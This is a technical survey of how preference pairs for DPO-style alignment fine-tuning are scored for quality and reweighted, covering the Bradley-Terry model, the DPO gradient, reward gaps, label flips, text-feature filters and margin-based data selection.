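# Estimating the quality of preference data and reweighting it during alignment fine-tuning

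## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and where a weight enters

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response as chosen and the other as rejected. Standard methods count every pair equally, although some labels are wrong and others record a choice between equally good responses. Reweighting methods estimate the quality of each pair and use the estimate to set how strongly, and in which direction, the pair moves the model.

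Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, found no consensus definition of "quality" in the literature, though most studies use it to mean correctness or cleanness. Wu also distinguishes measuring a property of the data from acting on it. This distinction matters for preference pairs because knowing that two responses are nearly tied doesn't settle what to do with the pair.

### How people and models make the pairs

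*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), which holds about 170,000 dialogues. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how crowdworkers compared two model responses to a prompt and marked the more helpful one or, in a separate collection, the more harmless one. For the harmlessness data, the workers also wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. Each record ends with two responses and a choice, with no measure of how much better the chosen response was.

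*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does have such a measure. It replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. It gathered 63,967 prompts, collected responses to each from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Pairs built from these scores have an explicit margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Standard training ignores the difference in margin between a pair with average scores of 4.5 and 2.0, whose margin is 2.5, and a pair with 4.25 and 4.0, whose margin is 0.25.

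Researchers usually test the trained model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to another model's. The judge is often a language model. AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark of this kind, uses a fixed set of instructions and a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version corrects for model judges' tendency to favour long answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

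Most training methods share one assumption about where the labels come from, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden reward r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of 3 means that the better response wins 95% of the time. At a gap of 1 it wins 73% of the time, and at 0.1 only 52%. So even a perfectly careful set of annotators, if they behave as the model assumes, will give 27 labels in 100 to the worse response when the gap is 1. A label that points the wrong way need not be anybody's mistake.

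The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. A label therefore carries no information about whether the responses are both excellent or both useless.

### Two ways to train on pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"), the loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model in training, so that its responses score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. This penalty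 is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' distributions over responses differ.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Mathematicians already knew the solution of the penalized problem: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

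r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and so it cancels.

What remains of the reward, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's is the implicit margin:

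m = β { log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] }.

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss on one pair is then −log σ(m). In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reported a win rate of about 61% against reference summaries, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO at its best setting. DPO became a standard method, and most work on weighting pairs builds on it. Ranking methods such as RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) also avoid reinforcement learning but use a different loss.

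### The weight that is already there

Training moves the policy's parameters θ against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction of a pair's update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales the size of that update. Standard DPO therefore already weights the pairs, and it recomputes every pair's weight at every step.

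Suppose β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts common practice at 0.03 to 0.1. Suppose also that the log-ratio is +4 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen response about 55 times the probability that the reference model gave it, an increase of about 2% per token on average over a 200-token answer. The margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 and the factor is σ(−1.0) = 0.27. With equal log-ratios, the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.50. If the policy has moved the wrong way, with log-ratios of −12 and +8, the margin is −2 and the factor is 0.88, more than three times the factor for the first pair.

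The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a factor of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out in its derivation. The differences grow during training. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs have reached a margin of 4, where the factor is 0.018, while the other 100 have a margin of −2. If the bracketed terms are of similar size, those 100 pairs supply about 84% of the total gradient magnitude. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally, for a variant of the DPO loss, that pairs the policy has not yet learned dominate the summed gradient. Because all pairs share the same parameters, updates from these pairs also shift the margins of the others.

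This factor is mostly desirable, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But a strongly negative margin may mean either that the policy has not yet learned what the pair teaches, or that the label is wrong and the policy is right. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that badly labelled pairs probably fall in the region where DPO makes strong updates. If most of the 100 stragglers are mislabelled, late training mostly fits the policy to wrong labels.

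Near-ties can dominate training in the same way. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an extreme example with two pairs of solutions to optimization problems and a loss that has no reference model. In one pair, the better solution leads by 10 points of reward and the policy favours neither, so the factor is about 0.50. In the other, the lead is only 0.01 points, but the policy strongly favours the slightly worse solution, so the factor is 0.92 and the pair has almost twice the influence on the update.

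The implicit margin also measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not which response it prefers. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by 20, and training halves the difference to 10. The margin is then 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the factor has dropped to 0.27, yet the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this as a failure of DPO itself, since a policy can reach a low loss while preferring the wrong response. Scoring pairs by their margin can therefore make a pair look learned while the policy still prefers the rejected response.

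### What can be wrong with a pair

Six defects recur in the literature, and they overlap.

- A flipped pair has the worse response marked as the better one.
- A tied pair has two responses of about equal quality. The annotator had to pick one, and the label carries little information.
- An ambiguous pair has responses that differ, but reasonable people rank them differently. In the summarization study of Rafailov and colleagues, human judges agreed with one another on 65% of comparisons between two strong systems and on 87% where one system was plainly weaker.
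- A pair can be poor in both responses. Its label may be correct, but neither response is worth imitating. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more to DPO than the gap between the two.
- A pair can be too hard, in that the policy lacks the knowledge or skill to see why the chosen response is better.
- A pair can be already learned, so that further training on it brings little except a risk of overfitting.

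Terminology varies. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, and counts a pair as tied if both responses are good, both are bad, or the policy's margin gives too little evidence either way. The first three defects concern the label, and the fourth concerns the text of the responses. The last two depend on the policy and change as it trains.

### Four things to do with it

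One can drop a pair, weight it, soften its target or reverse it. A single formula covers all four:

L = w [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) ].

Here w is the weight and ε is the probability given to the opposite label. Plain DPO has w = 1 and ε = 0. Dropping a pair sets w = 0, so filtering a dataset is the crudest form of weighting. Softening a label uses an ε between 0 and 1/2, and fully reversing it uses ε = 1. Differentiating the loss gives a push of β w (σ(−m) − ε) towards the chosen response. The table omits the common factor β, and negative values mean a push towards the response marked as rejected.

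| Treatment | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Drop (w = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the weight (w = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Soften slightly (ε = 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Soften fully (ε = 0.5) | 0.38 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Reverse (ε = 1) | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.73 |

Halving the weight slows the policy's movement but doesn't change where it ends up, since the push is positive at every margin. With a softened target, the push reaches zero at a finite margin. For ε = 0.1 this happens at m = 2.2, and beyond that the push reverses and pulls the margin back. For ε = 0.5, a natural choice for a tie, it happens at m = 0, where the policy has moved no further towards one response than towards the other. Dropping a tie has a weaker effect, because nothing then pulls its margin back towards zero when training on other pairs shifts it. Reversing a label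 is the most valuable treatment if the label really is flipped and the most damaging if it is not.

Some papers put the weight elsewhere, which changes what its value means. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) defines the weight as the probability that the annotation matches the true preference. A weight of one half therefore makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of zero reverses the pair instead of dropping it.

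A per-pair number can also replace β. *SP^2DPO* (2026) compares this with a weight on the loss and shows that the two are not equivalent. If a pair's log-ratios differ by 10, then at β = 0.1 its margin m is 1.0 and the push, now including β, is 0.027. Doubling the weight doubles the push to 0.054. Doubling β to 0.2 also doubles the margin, and the push falls slightly, to 0.024. At a margin of zero, both changes double the push. A larger β therefore concentrates training on pairs with margins near or below zero and reduces their push sooner as the log-ratio difference grows, while a fixed weight scales a pair's push by the same factor throughout training.

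### Fixed scores, recomputed scores and stop-gradient

Some quality scores exist before training starts and never change: a gap between GPT-4's ratings, a reward model's scores, a feature of the text. Others come from the policy and change at every step. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, use both. Their quality weight is σ(η(S_w − S_l)), where S_w and S_l are outside scores for the two responses and η is a scaling constant. Their starting point for the second weight is (1 − σ(m))^γ, which shrinks as the policy learns the pair; γ sets how sharply. (They later modify this form, because it made training unstable.)

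A fixed score can come from a stronger judge than the policy, but it cannot reflect that the policy has already learned a pair. A recomputed score can, and it takes almost no extra computation because DPO already calculates the margin. However, every margin is zero at first, so Cho and colleagues run plain DPO for a while before using margins to decide how to treat pairs. Researchers also disagree about whether such a score should increase or decrease the emphasis on pairs with low margins. The weight of Peng and colleagues strengthens DPO's existing emphasis on them. *FocalPO* (2025) multiplies the loss by σ(m)^γ, which reduces the influence of pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

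When the weight w is recomputed from the current policy during training, the gradient of w times the pair's loss ℓ has two parts, w∇ℓ and ℓ∇w. The first is the weighted DPO step. The second changes the policy in order to change the weight, so training can reduce the loss without learning anything, by shrinking the weights of the pairs with the highest losses. Stop-gradient removes the second part by treating the computed w as a constant. Cho and colleagues use it so that the policy cannot lower its loss by changing its own label assignments. *AdaDPO* (2026), which sets separate β values for the chosen and rejected responses, uses it because gradients through those coefficients would break the balance the coefficients are meant to create.

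Omitting the stop-gradient can reverse an update. Let w = σ(m), so that a pair gets more weight the more the policy agrees with its label, and take a pair at m = −2. With stop-gradient, the push is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.10, towards the chosen response. Without it, the full derivative gives a push of about 0.12 towards the rejected response. Every pair with a margin below about −0.54 then trains the policy against the pair's own label. That might suit a flipped pair, but it is unintended and affects correctly labelled, difficult pairs equally. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) derives a similar effect for models that score the steps of a solution, where the full gradient can weaken or reverse some updates.

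With a weight that falls as the margin rises, the extra part increases the push instead. For the unmodified weight of Peng and colleagues with γ = 1, the push at m = 0 is 0.25 with stop-gradient and 0.42 without. In either case, stop-gradient acts only within a single step. The next step computes a new weight from the updated policy, so with w = σ(m), a policy that drifts away from a correct label will keep lowering the weight of the pair that could have corrected it.

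## Scoring a pair by reward gap, response quality and surface features

### Large gaps and reliable labels

The explicit margin, the reward gap between the two responses, is the most common score that can be computed without the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap suggests a reliable label. The chance that the label favours the worse response falls from 0.38 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.05 at a gap of 3.

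These figures hold only for gaps in Bradley-Terry units. A judge who rates from 1 to 5 uses a different scale, and two rating points might correspond to a reward gap of 1 or of 5. A developer can still rank the pairs by their rating gaps, but has to compare the ratings with repeated human choices before turning a gap into an error probability.

Developers often apply the idea while they build the pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that scored several responses to each prompt, mostly from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

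Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, gave a formal argument for keeping only wide gaps. Suppose annotators prefer the first response with probability p, and let Δ be the reward model's score for that response minus its score for the other. With unlimited annotations, the loss on the pair would be −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). A dataset with one label per pair uses −log σ(Δ), as if p were 1. The two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ, and Lin and colleagues give the mean squared difference over the dataset as

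MSE = [Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²] × E[Δ²].

The error shrinks when p is high on average and varies little. If p averages 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, the first factor is 0.05. If it averages 0.9 with a variance of 0.0025, the factor is 0.0125, a quarter as large. More labels would also help, but Lin and colleagues calculate that each pair would need 28 to 97 annotations to estimate p with a 10% margin of error when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

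The derivation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, used to split the average into a product, is that p and Δ are unrelated. In practice, a good reward model produces a large Δ where p is high. The second is that the single label always favours the better response. If labels are random draws, the single-label loss is correct on average but noisy. Wide gaps still help, because the variance of one label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 at a gap of 3.

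To filter preference data, Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the data and compute each pair's preference difference (PD), the absolute difference between the scores of its two responses. They then train a new reward model on the pairs with the highest PD. Because PD is an absolute value, it doesn't depend on the label, so a pair can rank high even when the first reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one.

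As a check that PD tracks reliability, GPT-4 judged 512 HH pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest PD, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half and matched the dataset's label 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the lowest PD, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% and matched the label less than half the time.

The table gives GPT-4 win rates against the chosen responses in the HH test set, with the share of pairs kept in brackets. For DPO, Lin and colleagues computed PD from the implicit rewards of an already trained DPO model.

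| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best high-PD subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Each subset figure is the best result from several subset sizes, which somewhat overstates the filter's benefit. For Mistral, even a random 60% of the data beat the full set by 4.5 points, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Still, the high-PD subsets won in all four cases. The reward models trained on filtered data ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others, and the main difference was that they were more confident. Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50% to 60% of the data works best, and suggest that a stricter filter leaves preferences that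 are too simple.

### The gap or the chosen response

The reward gap can be wide because the chosen response is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. Pan and colleagues asked which of these matters for DPO, starting with the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that y is the chosen response and π_l(y) the probability that it is the rejected one, and suppose that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently.

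Take any two responses, a and b. The data contain a chosen over b with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and b chosen over a with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). The loss on these comparisons is lowest when σ(m) equals the share in which a wins, which requires

m(a, b) = log [π_w(a) / π_l(a)] − log [π_w(b) / π_l(b)].

By definition, m(a, b) is also β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β log [π(b)/π_ref(b)]. The two expressions agree for every pair at once if β log(π/π_ref) equals log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

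π(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x).

Pan and colleagues reach this result through a functional derivative. It holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, excellent, fair and poor, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The table lists probabilities in that order, with β set to 1 to keep the numbers readable.

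| Change to the data | Chosen | Rejected | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.36, 0.05 |
| Better chosen responses | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.22, 0.02 |
| Fewer fair, more poor rejected | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.03 |
| Fewer excellent, more poor rejected | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.23, 0.03 |

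Replacing fair rejected responses with poor ones widens the average gap, but the policy's share of excellent responses falls from 0.58 to 0.48. Fair responses are now chosen more often than rejected, so training favours them. Removing excellent responses from the rejected side raises the share to 0.74. Chosen and rejected responses therefore count equally in the formula, and the average gap alone doesn't determine the result. Pan and colleagues make the narrower claim that changing rejected responses matters little if the change affects only responses that are rarely chosen.

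At a practical β of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a ratio of 4 becomes a factor of about a million. The exact optimum would then put almost all its probability on the excellent response. Training usually stops long before that, so the formula predicts the direction in which the policy moves better than it predicts where the policy ends up.

Pan and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate rose only from 33.6% to 36.5% when the chosen response was always the best and the rejected one changed from "high" to "worst".

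A further test measured the effects of response quality and reward gap separately. At an average gap of about 3.5 reward points, raising the average score of the chosen responses by 2.2 points increased the win rate by 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 reward points increased the win rate by 0.8 points.

This doesn't refute Lin and colleagues. Pan and colleagues used the same reward model to order the responses and measure the gaps, so no label was wrong by that model's standard. But crowdworkers labelled the HH data, where choosing pairs with a wide gap also avoids unreliable labels.

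DPO almost reduces to imitating the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy. The gradient of log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the push away from rejected responses largely cancels out while margins are small. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues found win rates of 37.6% for this version of DPO and 35.8% for plain imitation of the chosen responses.

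### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are weaker than its own. Such pairs would be useless if DPO did little more than imitate chosen responses. Their simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference gave 1.1, and using pairs where both responses had three headings gave 6.1.

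Pan and colleagues' formula permits a policy much better than its chosen responses, although they thought it unreasonable to expect one. Suppose that in the three-response example the chosen responses are worse than the reference model's, with shares of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40, and the rejected ones are worse still, with shares of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The policy's share of excellent responses still rises from 0.20 to 0.42, because excellent responses are three times as common among the chosen as among the rejected.

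Geng and colleagues then tried this at full scale, also starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The model's standard preference data relies on responses from much larger models and on GPT-4o's ratings. They replaced it with pairs labelled only by model size, with a Qwen 2.5 3B response as chosen and a Qwen 2.5 1.5B response as rejected. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard data. GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average and the standard ones 4.44. The benchmark average rose even though GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on only 80.5% of pairs.

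Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 rating points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were as good as the policy's own. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion one left the policy worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this happened because DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were far better than the policy's own.

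They also proved a simplified case, in which a linear classifier learns from two teachers. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the correct vector. If the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, subtracting the weaker from the stronger leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. It also leaves errors in other directions, which do harm where they overlap with the student's own errors. A student with a cosine of 0.6 improves if 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) > 0.6 × overlap, which means the overlap must be below about 0.21. The overlap is usually that small in high dimensions, because unrelated errors are almost perpendicular.

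Two fixed language models can produce errors of a more systematic kind, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r. A rule that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both or neither response has them, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

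1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and adding more data from the same two models doesn't lower it. Opposite habits in different subjects can hide the problem. If the larger model uses bullet points 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one in mathematics and 60 points less often in coding, bullet points look uninformative in an even mixture of the two subjects, yet they predict 80% of the labels within each. The policy can then learn the formatting habit instead of response quality.

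Curci and colleagues tested this by regenerating the responses in an existing dataset with single pairs of models. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score across four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

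The method has nonetheless worked in a large open project. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate responses from Qwen3-32B made it worse, while training it with DPO to prefer those responses to ones from Qwen3-0.6B brought strong gains in mathematics and code. Nobody has yet explained why single-pair data worked for Olmo 3 and for Geng and colleagues but failed for Curci and colleagues, who mostly trained smaller or older models. A wide gap in average quality evidently doesn't guarantee that the policy learns quality from the pairs.

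### Gaps that are too wide

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a drawback to extreme reward gaps. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven points in the roughly normal distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 pairings.

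For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.1%. Keeping the same chosen response but rejecting one two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.1%. The lowest of 200 normal draws is on average only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so rejecting a response slightly further into the tail lowered the win rate by five points. The highest-lowest pairs also reached the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. Small gaps did even worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above. The "moderate" gap that worked best was therefore about four standard deviations wide.

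Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, offer a reason why no single gap suits every task. When the chosen responses come from the reference model, they derive the ideal distribution of rejected responses as

π_l ∝ π_ref × (π_ref / π*)^β,

where π* is the policy that training should reach. Solving the formula of Pan and colleagues for π_l gives the same answer. The further the target is from the reference model, the more the rejected responses should differ from the chosen ones.

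The best cut-off also varies between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) discounts pairs that the policy already separates by more than a threshold. Setting the threshold to cover 95% of pairs worked for a Llama 3 dataset with small reward gaps, while a Mistral dataset with large gaps needed 99.9%. Using the higher setting on the Llama data made the model repeat itself.

Much of the disagreement over gaps comes from differences in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues took rejected responses from the far tail of one policy's output, whereas Pan and colleagues chose from five responses by several models, and their worst responses did no harm. Pan's team and Geng's team trained the same model but emphasized different measures. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Pan and colleagues, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K only from 79.3%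 to 80.4%, which fits the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found. The large effect appeared on AlpacaEval 2, but results there were also mixed, since the model trained on the weak Qwen pairs scored 36.1% and the one trained on the standard data scored 32.8%.

With human labels, the reward gap is mainly useful for judging which labels to trust. When a reward model has already ordered the pairs, the gap needs to exceed a minimum, but above that minimum the quality of the chosen response is usually a better score than the size of the gap.

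### Dropping pairs that the policy has outgrown

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) introduced filtered DPO, an earlier method that filters pairs by the quality of the chosen response. At the start of each pass through the data, the policy writes a response to every prompt, and a reward model scores this response and the chosen one. If the policy's response scores higher, the method permanently drops the pair. The reward model stays fixed, but chosen responses must meet a higher standard as the policy improves.

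Morimura and colleagues argued that a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, raising the probability of a poor response takes probability away from better ones, while suppressing one good response leaves many other good ones available.

They tested the method on small Pythia models. In the HH experiment, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the responses came from the starting model and the rest from the original data. GPT-4o judged the trained models against the starting model. The filter raised the win rate from 54.3% with plain DPO to 62.8% for helpfulness, and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness. In a separate experiment, requiring the policy's response to win by a margin before dropping a pair generally made results worse.

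Because the rule depends on a single sampled response, it is partly random and becomes stricter with repeated passes. A chosen response that beats 80% of the policy's own responses has an 80% chance of being kept after one pass but only a 33% chance after five, even if the policy doesn't improve. The rule also ignores the rejected response. Geng and colleagues trained successfully on pairs whose chosen responses came from models about as strong as the policy or weaker, and the rule would have discarded many of those pairs.

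### Length, perplexity and similarity

Features of the text take less computation than a judge's scores, but each is only a rough substitute for quality. The most familiar is the difference in length. LLM-jp-4's developers excluded safety pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to prefer a certain length.

A longer response can also be better because it covers more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to evaluate quality, the longer output was the better one by design in 99.3% of the human comparisons, and annotators picked the better one in 66.9%. A filter on length would have removed correct labels along with biased ones. *JudgmentBench* also reversed the length order of some pairs and had returning annotators judge them again. It attributed half of the change in win rate to length. Shortening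 an answer usually removes some of its content, and the paper acknowledged that its estimate doesn't separate a bias towards length from a reaction to substance.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A high value can indicate garbled text or text that annotators struggle to follow. But perplexity also depends on how familiar the text is to the model, so specialist vocabulary or an unusual but correct solution can also raise it, and a fluent falsehood can have a low value.

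Overlap in wording is a poor guide to differences in reasoning quality. Two very similar responses are often equally good, but they may differ in one decisive place, such as a wrong sign in otherwise identical calculations, which makes the pair unusually informative. Low similarity is also ambiguous, since it may only reflect the styles of two different models. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) looked for differences in reasoning quality, which can persist even when both responses reach the same final answer. DPO on only the 1,000 pairs with the largest differences improved accuracy by up to 2% on easy mathematics and 2.32% on hard mathematics.

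### Predicting flipped labels from features

Instead of setting a cut-off for each feature by hand, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained a small model to combine them. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that some outside cause, such as distraction, then flips the label with probability ε. This probability differs from pair to pair. If p = σ(m) is the policy's probability for the recorded label, the loss is

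L = −log [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

A logistic regression predicts ε from six features: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Only the length features are independent of the policy. The log-probabilities are sums over all tokens, so they partly measure length as well.

Leaving out β, the push towards the chosen response becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

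At a margin of zero, this push is 0.50 when ε is 0, 0.40 when ε is 0.1, zero when ε is 0.5 and −0.40 when ε is 0.9, so a pair that is more likely flipped than not trains the policy in the opposite direction. At a margin of −2, an ε of 0.1 reduces the push from 0.88 to 0.43, whereas softening the label by the same amount reduces it only to 0.78. Even a small predicted risk of flipping therefore sharply reduces the influence of pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

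Xu and colleagues train the flip model during a warm-up, then alternate between updating it and updating the policy. They tested the method by flipping up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback. At 40%, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing. With FA-DPO, it ranked 70.8% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B at the same noise level, the win rate against the starting model was 56.1% with DPO and 68.5% with FA-DPO.

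These simulated flips suit FA-DPO because they follow the type of pattern it can fit. Xu and colleagues generated them with another logistic model on the same kinds of features and flipped every pair that scored above a threshold, although they allowed FA-DPO only the length features in these runs. The runs without added flips are a better guide to natural errors. In those runs, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly and DPO 68.2%, but their win rates were almost the same, at 66.9% for FA-DPO and 67.0% for DPO.

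None of the six features depends on which response is labeled "chosen". The regression can learn that annotators often mislabel long pairs of unequal length, but it can't identify which ones they mislabeled. If 30% of these pairs are mislabeled and their other features are alike, each receives an ε of 0.3. The policy's margin then has to separate the wrong labels from the right ones. At a margin of −2, the push falls from 0.88 to 0.12 both when the label is wrong and when it is correct but the policy hasn't learned it yet.

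## Scoring a pair by the model's own margin

Pairs with a low implicit margin may be mislabelled or not yet learned, and two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether to train on them. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the roughly 10% of pairs with the smallest margins because they expect these to teach the model most. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) discard such pairs as too hard for the model. Both papers report improvements over DPO on the full dataset.

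### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues compute the margin with two published models instead of the policy. One is a Llama 3 8B model after preference training, and the other is the same model before it. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes because each model processes both responses. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. On the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset, scoring, selection and DPO took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs.

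The policy in their DPO experiments was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
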